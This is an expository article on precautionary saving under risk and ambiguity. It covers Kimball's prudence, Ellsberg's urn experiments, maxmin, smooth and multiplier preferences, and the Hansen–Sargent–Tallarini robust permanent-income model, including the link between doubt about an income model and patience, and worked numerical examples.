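# Precautionary saving and insurance demand under ambiguity aversion and robust control

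## Saving for an uncertain future: risk, ambiguity and the ways to model distrust

Precautionary saving is the extra amount people save because their future income is uncertain, compared with what they would save if they were sure of getting the average. Households do it with bank deposits, firms with cash, and governments with holdings of foreign currency. The idea goes back to Keynes and Hicks. Heinzel and Peter's *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments* traces the formal theory to work by Hayne Leland, Agnar Sandmo, and Jacques Drèze and Franco Modigliani between 1968 and 1972.

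The early theory assumed that the saver knows the probabilities, a situation economists call risk. When the probabilities are unknown, economists speak of ambiguity, or of Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921. An ambiguity-averse person prefers known probabilities to unknown ones with the same average. Such a person does not always save more than others. Even risk raises saving only under a certain condition on preferences, so the case of known probabilities comes first.

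### The two-period saving problem

A household has wealth w today. Next period it will receive income y, whose size it does not yet know. It can put money into one safe asset, which pays back R for each unit saved. If it saves s, it consumes w − s now and y + Rs later. Consuming an amount c gives it utility u(c), and u is concave: each further unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before. Concavity of u is also what economists mean by risk aversion. The household multiplies next period's utility by a discount factor β, which is higher for more patient people, and chooses s to maximise

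u(w − s) + β E[u(y + Rs)]

where E is the average over the possible incomes, weighted by their probabilities. At the best s, provided no borrowing limit gets in the way, the first-order condition holds:

u′(w − s) = βR E[u′(y + Rs)]

Here u′ is marginal utility, the utility of one more unit of consumption. The left side is the utility the household loses by consuming one unit less today, and the right side is the utility it can expect to gain later from saving that unit. If the right side is larger, the household should save more, which raises marginal utility now and lowers it later until the two sides are equal.

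Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, pointed out that risk in later income can change today's consumption only through the expected marginal utility on the right. Suppose y becomes more spread out while its average stays the same. If marginal utility is a straight line, as it is when utility is quadratic, the bad outcomes raise it exactly as much as the good outcomes lower it, so expected marginal utility and saving do not change. This is true even though a household with quadratic utility is risk-averse and would pay to be rid of the risk. Saving goes up only if marginal utility is convex, meaning that it rises more when consumption falls than it drops when consumption rises by the same amount. This requires the third derivative of u to be positive.

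Leland found this condition in *Saving and Uncertainty* (1968), and Sandmo reached a closely related result in 1970. Kimball later named the condition prudence, which he described as "the propensity to prepare and forearm oneself in the face of uncertainty". Risk aversion, by contrast, is how much one dislikes the uncertainty. The two often go together, but they are different properties of the same function.

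### One household, with and without risk

Suppose a household has logarithmic utility, u(c) = log c, so its marginal utility, 1/c, is convex. It does not discount the future (β = 1) and earns no interest (R = 1). It has 100 now and next period will get 100 with probability 0.7 or 50 with probability 0.3, an average of 85.

Suppose first that it gets the 85 for certain. The first-order condition becomes 100 − s = 85 + s, so the household saves 7.5 and consumes 92.5 in both periods. Now put the risk back. The condition is

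1/(100 − s) = 0.7/(100 + s) + 0.3/(50 + s)

which reduces to 2s² + 115s − 1500 = 0, and the positive solution is s ≈ 10.96. The household saves about 11.0. Its precautionary saving is the difference, roughly 3.5.

The 3.5 arises because, under the risk, a household saving 7.5 would gain by saving more. Saving one more unit lowers utility today by 1/92.5, or about 0.0108, and raises expected utility tomorrow by 0.7/107.5 + 0.3/57.5, or about 0.0117. The gain exceeds the loss by some 8 percent, and most of the excess comes from the state in which the household has only 57.5 to live on. For a household with quadratic utility, the loss and gain would be equal at 7.5, so it would save no more.

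Kimball also showed how to measure the strength of the motive. His index of prudence, −u‴/u″, has the same form as the standard index of risk aversion, −u″/u′, but uses derivatives one order higher. For logarithmic utility, prudence is 2/c and risk aversion is 1/c. He then asked what certain loss would have the same effect on today's consumption as the risk does. Here it is about 6.9, since a household sure of getting 78.1 next period would also consume 89.0 today and save 11.0. Yet the household would give up only about 3.2 of next period's consumption to be rid of the risk. The first figure is larger because logarithmic utility has decreasing absolute risk aversion (richer people mind a gamble of a given size less), and Kimball proved that the precautionary motive is then stronger than risk aversion. His approximation for small risks, half the variance times the index of prudence, gives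 5.5 instead of 6.9, a sizeable error that reflects how large a risk it is to lose half of one's income.

This simplified model has only two periods, and the household cannot work more hours when times are bad. The single function u also determines both how much the household dislikes risk and how readily it moves consumption from one period to another when the return on saving rises (its elasticity of intertemporal substitution). These two attitudes need not go together, and more general models separate them. For the question of distrust, however, the assumption that matters is that the household knows the number 0.3.

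### Ellsberg's choices

A household might get such a number by looking at layoffs in its industry, asking around, or guessing. Under the theory that prevailed in the 1950s, the source of the number did not matter much. Leonard Savage had shown in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms behaves as though they had a probability for every event and maximised expected utility. Ambiguity would then make no difference to behaviour, because people would treat it as risk.

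Daniel Ellsberg doubted this, and in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) he set out two thought experiments that are still central to the field. In one, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. When people can bet on either red or black to win $100, most choose red. When they can bet on either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow" for the same prize, most choose "black or yellow".

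No probabilities fit both choices. Someone who prefers betting on red to betting on black must think red is more likely. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that yellow now wins too, whichever bet you take. "Red or yellow" must then be more likely than "black or yellow", and that person should bet on it. The popular choices therefore violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that the choice between two actions should not depend on what happens in cases where both pay the same.

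The other experiment uses two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black, and the other holds red and black in an unknown ratio. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but for either colour they prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix. Ellsberg reported that many still preferred that urn when only 49 of its balls were winners, and that seeing two or four balls from the unknown urn hardly changed the pattern.

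Ellsberg had, by his own account, gathered the answers "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", from colleagues among others, though he could point to an almost identical experiment by John Chipman that came out the same way. A small minority preferred the unknown urn. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson obeyed the axioms, or said they would. The first answers impressed Ellsberg less than the fact that people kept to them after he had explained the contradiction. Savage was among those who did so "when last tested by me", Ellsberg wrote.

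Ellsberg's explanation was that people respond to the quality of their information as well as its content, so they may have a best estimate but little confidence in it. He proposed that they value each action at a weighted average of its expected utility under the best estimate and its expected utility under the worst distribution that still seems reasonable, with more weight on the worst when confidence is low. He imagined a defender of Savage objecting that the best estimate already accounts for the bad possibilities, so the rule counts them twice. His conservative bettor replies that he would back the estimate "if we were betting with pennies", but that with a lot at stake he also wants to know how much he might reasonably expect to lose. Ellsberg did not claim to have proved this behavior rational, but he thought it out of the question to call it irrational, and admitted that he behaved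 this way himself. He also said that such people do not actually expect the worst, but act as though it were somewhat more likely than they think it is.

### Maxmin, smooth and multiplier preferences

Economists have since modeled this attitude in several ways, three of which dominate work on saving. In each formula below, f is an action (a bet, or a decision to save some amount), u(f) is its utility in each possible state of the world, and V(f) is the value the decision-maker puts on it.

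Maxmin preferences come from Gilboa and Schmeidler, who published them in 1989:

V(f) = min over π in C of E_π[u(f)]

C is the set of probability distributions, or priors, that the decision-maker considers possible, and E_π is the average under a prior π in C. The decision-maker calculates each action's expected utility under every prior in C and picks the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the formula from axioms. They weakened the usual independence condition, so that mixing two actions with a third has to preserve their ranking only if the third gives the same result in every state. They also assumed that someone indifferent between two actions finds hedging by mixing them at least as good as choosing either one. If a person's choices satisfy these axioms and the person is not indifferent between all actions, C is unique. Ellsberg's rule is the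 special case in which C consists of the reasonable distributions, each moved part of the way towards the best estimate.

Smooth ambiguity preferences are the work of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*:

V(f) = Σ_π μ(π) φ(E_π[u(f)])

Here μ(π) is the weight that the decision-maker gives to prior π, and φ is an increasing function applied to the expected utility under each prior before averaging. For example, a manager might consult several experts who give different probabilities of success, and use μ to weight each expert by how much he trusts them. If φ is linear, the weights and priors combine into one average distribution, and the manager maximises ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, he dislikes variation in expected utility across the experts' probabilities, for a given average.

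Multiplier preferences are the static form of robust control, a method that Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought from engineering into economics, and which they set out in 2001:

V(f) = min over q of { E_q[u(f)] + θ R(q‖p) }

The distribution p is the approximating model, which the decision-maker uses but does not fully trust. An imaginary opponent may replace p with any other distribution q, subject to a penalty of θR(q‖p). R(q‖p) is the relative entropy of q with respect to p, the average of log(q/p) under q. It is zero if q equals p and grows as the two become easier to tell apart with data. When θ is very high, the opponent leaves p alone and the decision-maker behaves as though he trusted it completely. When θ is low, the opponent distorts p a lot. The minimising q is the worst-case model. To form it, the opponent multiplies the probability of each state by exp(−u/θ) and rescales,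 which shifts probability from good states to bad ones. Hansen and Sargent use the method mostly for decisions over many periods, such as those of a consumer who doubts the process that generates his income.

Ellsberg's urn illustrates the three models. Suppose the prize is worth 6 units of utility and the best estimate of each colour's probability is one third. For the maxmin bettor, C contains every mix of the 60 unknown balls. The smooth bettor gives equal weight to the two extremes, all black and all yellow, and has φ(x) = −2e^(−x/2), an exponential form that Klibanoff and colleagues connect with constant ambiguity aversion. The multiplier bettor has θ = 6, and his opponent may change only the split between black and yellow. The table gives the value of each bet in units of expected utility, which for the smooth bettor requires applying the inverse of φ at the end.

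| Bet | Best estimate | Maxmin | Smooth | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three bettors choose red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as most of Ellsberg's respondents did. The multiplier bettor does so only because his opponent cannot change the share of red balls. If the opponent could, the bettor would be indifferent between red and black, since both have a chance of one third in the approximating model. So anyone who uses multiplier preferences has to specify which probabilities the decision-maker distrusts.

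The models differ mainly in how they limit what the decision-maker fears. A maxmin decision-maker fears every prior in a fixed set and none outside it. A smooth one puts a weight on every prior, and the curvature of φ determines how much the bad ones count. A multiplier decision-maker excludes no distortion in advance, except those that give positive probability to events p rules out. Each distortion carries a penalty, so he most fears those that do great harm for a small penalty. If the prize doubles, distortion does more damage for the same penalty, so a multiplier bettor who has bet on black behaves as though the chance of black had dropped from about 0.18 to about 0.08, whereas the maxmin bettor's worst prior does not change.

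A person's C may be large because he knows little or because he is cautious. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in the working-paper version of their article, object that the maxmin formula cannot separate the two. In their smooth model, μ describes the person's information and φ his attitude to ambiguity, and maxmin is the extreme case in which ambiguity aversion becomes infinite. The objection seems fair for predicting how a more cautious person would behave with the same information, but the smooth model requires the decision-maker to put weights on priors he may know next to nothing about. Not knowing which model is right also differs from suspecting that all of them are wrong. Hansen and Miao (2018) treat both concerns together in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*.

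In all three models the decision-maker acts as if his beliefs were more pessimistic than his best estimate. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, derive the distorted probability for the smooth model as E[p φ′(U)] / E[φ′(U)], where p is the probability of the bad event under a given prior, U is the expected utility under that prior, and the average runs over priors. Since φ′ is larger where U is small, priors with low expected utility get extra weight. In the urn, a person who has bet on black acts as though its chance were 0 under maxmin, 0.08 under the smooth model and 0.18 under the multiplier model. If he had bet on "red or yellow" instead, he would act as though yellow were the rare colour. Because his pessimistic beliefs depend on which bet he takes, no single probability distribution can account for Ellsberg's choices.

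An ambiguity-averse household does not necessarily save more than one that knows the odds it faces. If our household did not know the chance of getting only 50, pessimism would push the figure it acts on above 0.3, and this alone would raise its saving above 11.0. But Alary and colleagues warn that ambiguity aversion is not the same as greater risk aversion, and they cite a result of Gollier's in which it makes an investor buy more of an ambiguous asset. *Precautionary Saving Behaviour under Ambiguity* (Suen, 2022) compares households whose income is certain, risky with known odds, or ambiguous. Under fairly ordinary-looking conditions, the household with ambiguous income saves more than the one with certain income but may save less than the one that knows its odds. Distrust makes the household act as if low income were more likely, but in the smooth model it also changes how much a gain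 in next period's utility is worth relative to consumption today. Depending on the shape of φ, this second effect can reduce saving.

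## The permanent-income consumer who doubts his income model

In *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini (1999) study a consumer with an infinite horizon who doubts his income model. He would do no precautionary saving if he trusted the model, so any he does must come from distrust. Their epigraph is Descartes's supposition of a malignant being "whose whole endeavours are directed toward deceiving me". The consumer plans as though such a being existed, without believing that it does, because he wants a plan that also holds up under less hostile errors in his model.

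### The consumer who trusts his model

The starting point is the permanent-income hypothesis, Milton Friedman's idea from 1957 that people base their spending on what they expect to earn over the long run, and not on this year's income. In the usual mathematical version, a consumer gets utility −(c − b)² from consuming c, where b is a bliss point, the level of consumption beyond which he wants no more. At the start of period t he has financial wealth a_t, interest included, and he earns income y_t. Whatever he does not spend earns the gross return R:

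a_{t+1} = R(a_t + y_t − c_t)

Assume that βR = 1, so that the interest he earns by waiting exactly makes up for his impatience. His best plan is then

c_t = (1 − β)[a_t + E_t(y_t + βy_{t+1} + β²y_{t+2} + …)]

The expected value of the sum in the round brackets is his human wealth, the present value of the income he expects. He adds it to his financial wealth and spends the share 1 − β of the total, which keeps the total constant on average. His consumption therefore changes only when he gets news about his income, and the best forecast of his consumption next period is his consumption now. Robert Hall derived this random walk in 1978.

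Quadratic utility removes the ordinary precautionary motive, and βR = 1 keeps the consumer from running down his wealth out of impatience. Wang, in *Caballero Meets Bewley*, considers neither assumption plausible, but they are useful here because they leave a baseline with no precautionary saving.

Suppose β is 0.95, which makes R about 1.053, and that income has two components. The permanent component changes each period by a random shock with a standard deviation of 0.15 and never drifts back. The transitory component has a standard deviation of 0.30 and lasts for one period only. These numbers come from QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings*, an online lecture that works through a simplified form of the 1999 model. If a permanent shock raises income by 1, human wealth goes up by 1/(1 − β) = 20 and consumption by 0.05 × 20 = 1. If a transitory shock raises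 income by 1, human wealth goes up by 1 and consumption by only 0.05, and the consumer saves the rest. From one period to the next his consumption changes by

c_{t+1} − c_t = 0.15ε₁ + 0.015ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the permanent and transitory shocks, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variance of this change is α², and here it is 0.15² + 0.015² = 0.0227. Transitory shocks cause 80 percent of the variance of surprises in income, yet 99 percent of α² comes from the permanent shock.

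Because his utility is quadratic, this consumer would save the same amount if both standard deviations doubled, a property that economists call certainty equivalence.

### The opponent

Now suppose the consumer suspects that his income model is wrong. Hansen and colleagues let the imaginary opponent of robust control shift the mean of each income shock, at a price. This game between consumer and opponent has a Bellman equation, which defines the value of being in a given situation as the utility the consumer gets now plus the discounted value of the situation that follows:

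V(x) = max over c, min over v of { −(c − b)² + β(θ v·v + E[V(x′)]) }

Here x contains the consumer's wealth and the current components of his income, which are all that matters for the future, and x′ is its value next period. In x′ each income shock ε is replaced by ε + v, where v is the opponent's shift of the shock's mean, in standard deviations. The penalty θv·v is θ times the sum of the squared shifts. It has a plus sign because the opponent minimizes the whole expression, and the penalty raises it with each shift he makes. The relative entropy between the original and shifted models of a shock is v²/2, so apart from a factor of two this is the penalty of multiplier preferences. Economists often write σ = −1/θ. At σ = 0 the consumer trusts his model completely, and the more negative σ is, the more he doubts it.

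The opponent can make v depend on the consumer's wealth and past income, so he can do more than lower income by a constant amount. For example, he can follow one bad year with another. The game therefore covers errors in the consumer's beliefs about how his income evolves, as well as errors about his average income.

Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, distinguish the true model, which generates the data and which nobody knows, from the approximating model and the worst-case model. Their consumer sees only his total income and has to estimate how much of it is permanent, as a worker might after a pay cut. The opponent can therefore also distort that estimate.

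### Why he saves more

The two-period household of the earlier example had 100 now and expected 85 on average next period, with β = R = 1. If its utility is quadratic, it saves 7.5 however uncertain next period's income is. But if an opponent lowered the average to 78, it would save (100 − 78)/2 = 11, the same amount that risk led the household with logarithmic utility to save. The opponent can change the quadratic household's saving because it shifts mean income, to which the household still responds.

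The same thing happens over many periods. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, show that the consumer keeps his old consumption function and changes only the forecasts that he puts into it. When βR = 1 he consumes

c_t = (1 − β)[a_t + Ê_t(y_t + βy_{t+1} + β²y_{t+2} + …)]

where Ê is the average under the worst-case model. As long as he consumes less than the bliss point, this average is lower than the one under the approximating model, so he spends less and saves more. Hansen and Sargent also remove the random shocks from the game, leaving only the opponent's shifts, and get exactly the same consumption rule. So the randomness itself is not what makes him save.

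The spread of income still matters indirectly. The opponent's penalty is measured in standard deviations of the income shock, so the noisier the shock, the more income he can take away for a given penalty. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* illustrates this with a small control problem. A decision-maker who trusts the model has the same best rule at every noise level, while the best rule for one who doubts it depends on θ and on the noise, and approaches the ordinary rule as θ grows.

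Building on work in control theory by David Jacobson and Peter Whittle, Hansen and Sargent show that a consumer who fully trusts his model follows the same rule as one who doubts it if he has an extra aversion, of strength σ, to risk in his future utility. An observer could not tell from his saving whether he distrusts his model or has this extra aversion to risk.

### Why bad shocks last in the worst-case model

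The worst-case model has a simple formula for one group of doubting consumers. Doubt makes a consumer save more and impatience makes him save less, and Hansen and colleagues proved that for any moderate σ there is a discount factor β̂ below β at which the two cancel. A consumer with σ and β̂ then consumes exactly as the trusting consumer with β does. Let g be the gap between the bliss point and his consumption, b − c. Under the approximating model g follows a random walk whose steps have variance α². The opponent wants to make g large, and QuantEcon shows that his best shift is proportional to g. Under the worst-case model, therefore,

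g_{t+1} = ζg_t + αε, with ζ = 1/(1 + σα²/(1 − β))

where ε is a shock with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The formula for ζ follows from two conditions:

1. The opponent pushes until a little more shift would cost him as much in penalty as it adds in harm. This gives ζ = 1/(1 + σα²Q), where Q is the total discounted harm, net of penalties, that follows from a gap of 1.
2. The consumer, who plans as though the gap will grow by the factor ζ each period, must not want to move spending between periods. This requires β̂Rζ = 1, or equivalently β̂ζ = β.

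The harm from a gap of 1 is 1 now, plus β̂ζQ from next period on, net of the penalty. So Q = 1 + βQ, which gives Q = 1/(1 − β). Substituting this into the first condition gives the formula above.

The last column of the table gives the gap that the consumer in the example plans to have thirty periods after a shock opens a gap of 1.

| σ | θ | β̂ | ζ | Gap after 30 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.950 | 1 | 1 |
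| −0.02 | 50 | 0.941 | 1.009 | 1.3 |
| −0.05 | 20 | 0.928 | 1.023 | 2.0 |
| −0.09 | 11 | 0.911 | 1.043 | 3.5 |

In the approximating model, shocks are independent across periods. In the worst-case model, a fall in permanent income widens the gap, which leads the opponent to shift the next shocks further down, and this widens the gap again. At σ = −0.05, the shift is about 0.15 standard deviations for each unit of gap. This would be hard to notice in a single year, but it recurs every period and has doubled the damage after thirty periods.

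Nearly all of the shift falls on the permanent shock. A one-standard-deviation shift carries the same penalty for either shock, but it lowers consumption by 0.15 when applied to the permanent shock and by 0.015 when applied to the transitory one. The opponent therefore does best to shift the permanent shock by ten times as many standard deviations. Since the penalty rises with the square of the shift, the permanent shock accounts for 99 percent of the penalty, the same as its share of α².

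If income falls by 1 for n periods, consumption falls by 1 − βⁿ, which is 0.05 for one period, 0.40 for ten and 1 for a permanent fall. Saving therefore absorbs most of a short fall in income but little of a long one. *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) makes this point in terms of frequencies. Any path of income is a sum of fast and slow waves, and the permanent-income consumer is most vulnerable to errors about the slowest ones, because saving already smooths the fast ones. A consumer who doubts the income model therefore worries far more about decades of stagnating wages than about a bad month. In QuantEcon's formulas, lowering σ from 0 to −0.05 multiplies the discounted variation in the gap by about 3.2 at the slowest frequencies and reduces it by about 1 percent at the fastest.

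### The breakdown point

The consumer cannot doubt his model without limit. The opponent's harm in each period is proportional to the square of the gap, so under the worst-case model it grows by the factor ζ² every period, while the consumer discounts it by β̂. The total is finite only if β̂ζ² is less than 1. Since β̂ζ = β, this is the same as βζ < 1, or ζ < R. Putting in the formula for ζ gives

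σ > −(1 − β)²/α²

In the example, the limit is −0.0025/0.0227, or about −0.11, which corresponds to a θ of about 9.1. At this limit, ζ reaches R, about 1.053, and β̂ has fallen to β², or 0.9025. Beyond this breakdown point, the penalty for shifting the shocks is too small to limit the harm the opponent can do, and the problem has no solution.

The limit depends almost entirely on the permanent shock and patience. Doubling the standard deviation of the permanent shock moves the limit from −0.11 to −0.028, while doubling that of the transitory shock moves it only to −0.107. Raising β from 0.95 to 0.99 moves it to −0.0044, because a more patient consumer gives more weight to the distant periods, where the worst-case gap is largest.

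QuantEcon derives this limit for consumers who behave like the trusting one and whose discount factor β̂ falls as their doubt grows. A consumer whose discount factor stays at 0.95 as his doubt grows solves a different problem. The value −0.11 also depends on the units of income, so we cannot judge from it whether a consumer near the limit is unreasonably fearful. Economists judge that by asking how easily data could distinguish the worst-case model from the approximating one.

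### How much he saves, and how this differs from prudence

Hansen and colleagues fitted their model to quarterly US data on consumption and investment from 1970 to 1996, treating the country as a single consumer. They included habit, which makes utility depend on consumption relative to a weighted average of past consumption. The model fitted clearly worse without it. They estimated β at 0.9971 and found two components of income. One is nearly gone after three years, and the other fades by only about 0.2 percent a quarter.

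QuantEcon's lecture *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, named after the paper, calculates how strongly a consumer without habit who trusts his income model would respond to a shock to each component of income. Consumption moves by 2 percent of the initial change in income after a shock to the short-lived component and by 41 percent after a shock to the persistent one. The 41 percent is much too low, because the calculation stops after 50 quarters and the shock lasts far longer. Over the whole future, the same formula gives almost 200 percent, since the shock grows to more than three times its initial size before it slowly fades. The opponent thus has even more reason to concentrate on persistent income than in the example.

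For the amount of extra saving, the useful comparison is between two consumers with the same discount factor. Hansen and Sargent made it with a single income process based on these estimates and βR = 1. They found

trusting consumer: g_{t+1} = g_t + 4.38ε

doubting consumer (σ = −0.0000002): g_{t+1} = 0.9976g_t + 8.05ε

Both equations describe what happens if the approximating model is correct. The doubting consumer's gap shrinks by 0.24 percent a quarter on average, so his consumption tends to rise over time, but it starts lower than the trusting consumer's. With quadratic utility, the gap is a fixed multiple of how far the consumer's total wealth falls short of what he would need to afford the bliss point for ever. The coefficients on ε imply that the doubting consumer's multiple is 1.84 times as large (8.05/4.38). If the bliss point is 1,000 and the trusting consumer spends 900, a doubting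 consumer with the same wealth spends about 816. On average, his spending takes about 250 quarters, or 63 years, to catch up with the other's.

These amounts depend on the bliss point b, because it does not cancel out of the doubting consumer's rule when βR = 1. The further he is below b, the more he saves. In the trusting consumer's rule b does cancel, so it cannot be estimated from his consumption data, and Hansen and colleagues simply set it to 32. Doubt therefore raises saving in the model, but the amount depends on the values chosen for both θ and b.

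When βR = 1, expected spending grows for a prudent consumer as well as for one who doubts his income model. The prudent consumer's extra saving comes from convex marginal utility, but Hansen and Sargent point out that the doubting consumer's does not depend on the third derivative of utility.

The two motives also lead to different consumption rules. The doubting consumer, like the trusting one, spends the same share of his financial wealth and his human wealth, so an extra dollar in the bank raises his spending as much as an extra dollar of expected future wages. In the usual models with convex marginal utility, a prudent consumer spends less out of expected wages than out of money in the bank, because the wages may not come.

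Prudent consumers and consumers who doubt their income model also respond differently to lasting changes in income. Carroll (2009) studied impatient, prudent consumers who face both permanent and transitory shocks. They aim for a certain ratio of wealth to permanent income, so a permanent raise leaves them with too little wealth for their new income, and they save part of it for a while. Their consumption therefore rises by less than their permanent income does. Hansen and Sargent's doubting consumer changes his spending by more than the income shock. A shock of one standard deviation is 5.6 in their units, and it moves spending by 4.4 for a consumer who trusts the model and by 8.0 for one who doubts it. Good news brings the doubting consumer closer to the bliss point, which makes his worst case milder, so he spends the raise and some of what he would otherwise have saved. Bad news makes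 him cut spending by more than he lost. The quadratic utility is partly responsible, since it makes the worst-case shift in income proportional to his distance from the bliss point. With another utility function the overreaction might be smaller or disappear.

Luo and Young (2016) found that model misspecification affects a consumer more strongly when he pays only limited attention to his finances. Nie, Luo and Young (2015) modeled an economy in which everyone doubts his income model, using a utility function that separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. In this economy, doubt lowers the interest rate because households try to save more, and a typical consumer would give up about 15 percent of his initial wealth to be rid of the doubt.

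## Why saving data cannot tell distrust from patience

A household that saves more than the permanent-income model predicts may distrust its income model, or it may be patient. Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini showed in 1999 that, within their model, data on income, consumption and saving cannot distinguish the two explanations. Their two theorems on this seem to contradict each other, because in one a doubting consumer behaves like a trusting one only if he is less patient, while in the other a trusting consumer behaves like a doubting one only if he is more patient.

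### Two ways to copy a saver

The two-period household from the earlier examples shows why both can be true. With quadratic utility and a discount factor of 1, it saved 7.5 when it trusted its expected income of 85, and 11 when it planned for an income of 78. The table adds two households with other discount factors, using a bliss point of 150.

| Household | Income it plans for | Discount factor | Saving |
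|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 85 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Doubting | 78 | 1 | 11 |
| Doubting, less patient | 78 | 0.89 | 7.5 |
| Trusting, more patient | 85 | 1.13 | 11 |

Doubt adds 3.5 to saving, so a doubting household must be less patient if it is to save only 7.5, and a trusting household must be more patient if it is to save 11. A discount factor above 1 makes sense here because, at zero interest, only a household that cares more about next period than about this one would choose rising consumption. Doubt and patience both raise saving in each comparison. The discount factor falls in the first, where the doubting household adjusts, and rises in the second, where the trusting household does.

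QuantEcon describes a concern for robustness as "indistinguishable from an increase in impatience", meaning that a consumer who distrusts his model must also be more impatient for his saving to look like that of one who trusts it. The wording can misleadingly suggest that distrust reduces saving.

### The formulas

With an infinite horizon, start from a trusting consumer whose discount factor β satisfies βR = 1. A consumer with doubt σ chooses the same consumption and saving in every period if his discount factor is

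β̂ = β + σα²β/(1 − β)

Here α² is the variance of the trusting consumer's changes in consumption. In the running example, α² is 0.0227, and with σ = −0.05 the formula converts a discount factor of 0.95 to 0.928. The formula follows from β̂ζ = β and the expression for ζ in the previous section, and it holds for σ above the breakdown point of −0.11. The interest rate and the income process are fixed, and neither consumer's spending tends to rise or fall over time.

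Now suppose instead that the doubting consumer is the one with βR = 1. No impatience offsets his doubt, so his consumption starts lower and tends to rise. A trusting consumer follows the same plan if his discount factor is

β̃ = β(1 + β)/(2(1 + σα²)) × [1 + √(1 − 4β(1 + σα²)/(1 + β)²)]

This equals β when σ is 0 and is higher for any negative σ.

The value of α² depends on the consumer's spending plan, and this formula needs the variance under the plan that the two consumers share. In the example, a doubting consumer with βR = 1 and σ = −0.05 responds 1.76 times as strongly to shocks, which raises α² to 0.0704. The trusting consumer then needs a discount factor of 0.990. QuantEcon plots the formula with α² still at 0.0227, which gives 0.967 and understates the patience needed to match this much doubt.

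Luo and Young (2016), in *Induced uncertainty, market price of risk, and the dynamics of consumption*, avoid the problem by working with the variance of news about total wealth, which does not depend on how the consumer spends. Call it S. It equals the trusting consumer's α² divided by (1 − β)², or 9.09 in the example. In the notation used here, their result is

β̃ = β(1 + βσS)/(1 + σS)

and it also gives 0.990 at σ = −0.05. From about σ = −0.056, roughly half way to the breakdown point, β̃ exceeds 1. The trusting consumer's discounted utility then has no finite sum, so patience can stand in only for the milder half of the doubt that the model allows.

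### An economy of people who save alike

QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model* extends the argument from one consumer to a whole economy. Its consumers face their own income shocks and can trade only a safe one-period bond. They differ in how much they doubt their income model, but each has the discount factor β̂ that matches his degree of doubt, so they all follow the same saving rule. The interest rate that clears the bond market therefore does not depend on how many doubters there are.

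The lecture computes results for four types. The third column gives the gap each type plans to have in 40 quarters if his gap today is 1. The last column gives the detection error probability (explained later in this section), which measures how hard it is to rule out his worst case.

| Doubt σ | Discount factor | Worst-case gap after 40 quarters | Detection error probability, 40 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
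| 0 | 0.9500 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −0.033 | 0.9357 | 1.8 | 0.43 |
| −0.066 | 0.9215 | 3.4 | 0.33 |
| −0.099 | 0.9072 | 6.3 | 0.23 |

When QuantEcon solved each type's problem separately, the four saving rules agreed to eleven decimal places. In a simulation of 20,000 such consumers over 40 quarters, the correlation between a person's doubt and his consumption was −0.0002. Each person's doubt offsets his impatience in every period, so the most patient do not end up with all the wealth, as they normally would when people differ in patience and face one interest rate.

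The match between patience and doubt must be precise. If a doubter's discount factor is 1 percent too high or too low, at least one coefficient in his rule changes by 0.26 or more, while the largest coefficient in the common rule is 1. Nobody has offered a reason why people's impatience should line up so closely with their doubts, so the economy hardly describes a real population. But it shows that an economist who knows everyone's income, consumption and wealth still could not work out how much any of them doubts. In a real population, doubters would probably save more than others, but the economist could attribute the extra saving to patience.

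The four types act on very different forecasts, but asking consumers for their forecasts may not tell the types apart. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty*, describe a doubting consumer's pessimism as "the consumer's instrument for constructing valuations that are robust to misspecifications". If you asked him what he expects to earn, he could honestly give the forecast of the approximating model, as a trusting consumer would. A useful survey would have to include a question about how far he trusts that forecast.

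### Why asset prices differ

How much a consumer saves in a safe bond depends on how much he values a guaranteed payment next period, and the two consumers in the first theorem value it equally. The doubter discounts the payment more heavily, but he also expects to need it more, and the two effects cancel. They do not cancel for an asset with an uncertain payoff.

The trusting consumer with β = 0.95 and his doubting counterpart with σ = −0.05 and β̂ = 0.928 are both one unit short of the bliss point. Each can buy an asset whose payoff rises and falls with his own consumption and has a standard deviation of 1. Measured in next period's money, the trusting consumer values the asset at 0.15 less than a certain payment equal to its average payoff, because it pays least when he most needs the money. The doubting consumer makes almost the same deduction, but he also plans as though the average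 payoff were 0.15 lower, because that is how far his imaginary opponent shifts the shock. He therefore values the asset at about 0.30 less than the certain payment.

Economists call this deduction per unit of standard deviation the market price of risk. In 2002, Hansen and colleagues called the part that comes from doubt a "market price of Knightian uncertainty". It matters because shares have historically earned much more than safe bonds, and the ordinary permanent-income consumer is not nearly averse enough to risk to explain the difference. As QuantEcon explains, Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini therefore first used US consumption and investment data to estimate a version of the model in which the consumer has no doubts. This yields a curve of pairs of σ and β̂ that fit equally well, and they then used asset prices to choose among the pairs. Their model can produce a high enough price of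 risk, but Luo and Young point out that it needs strong habits.

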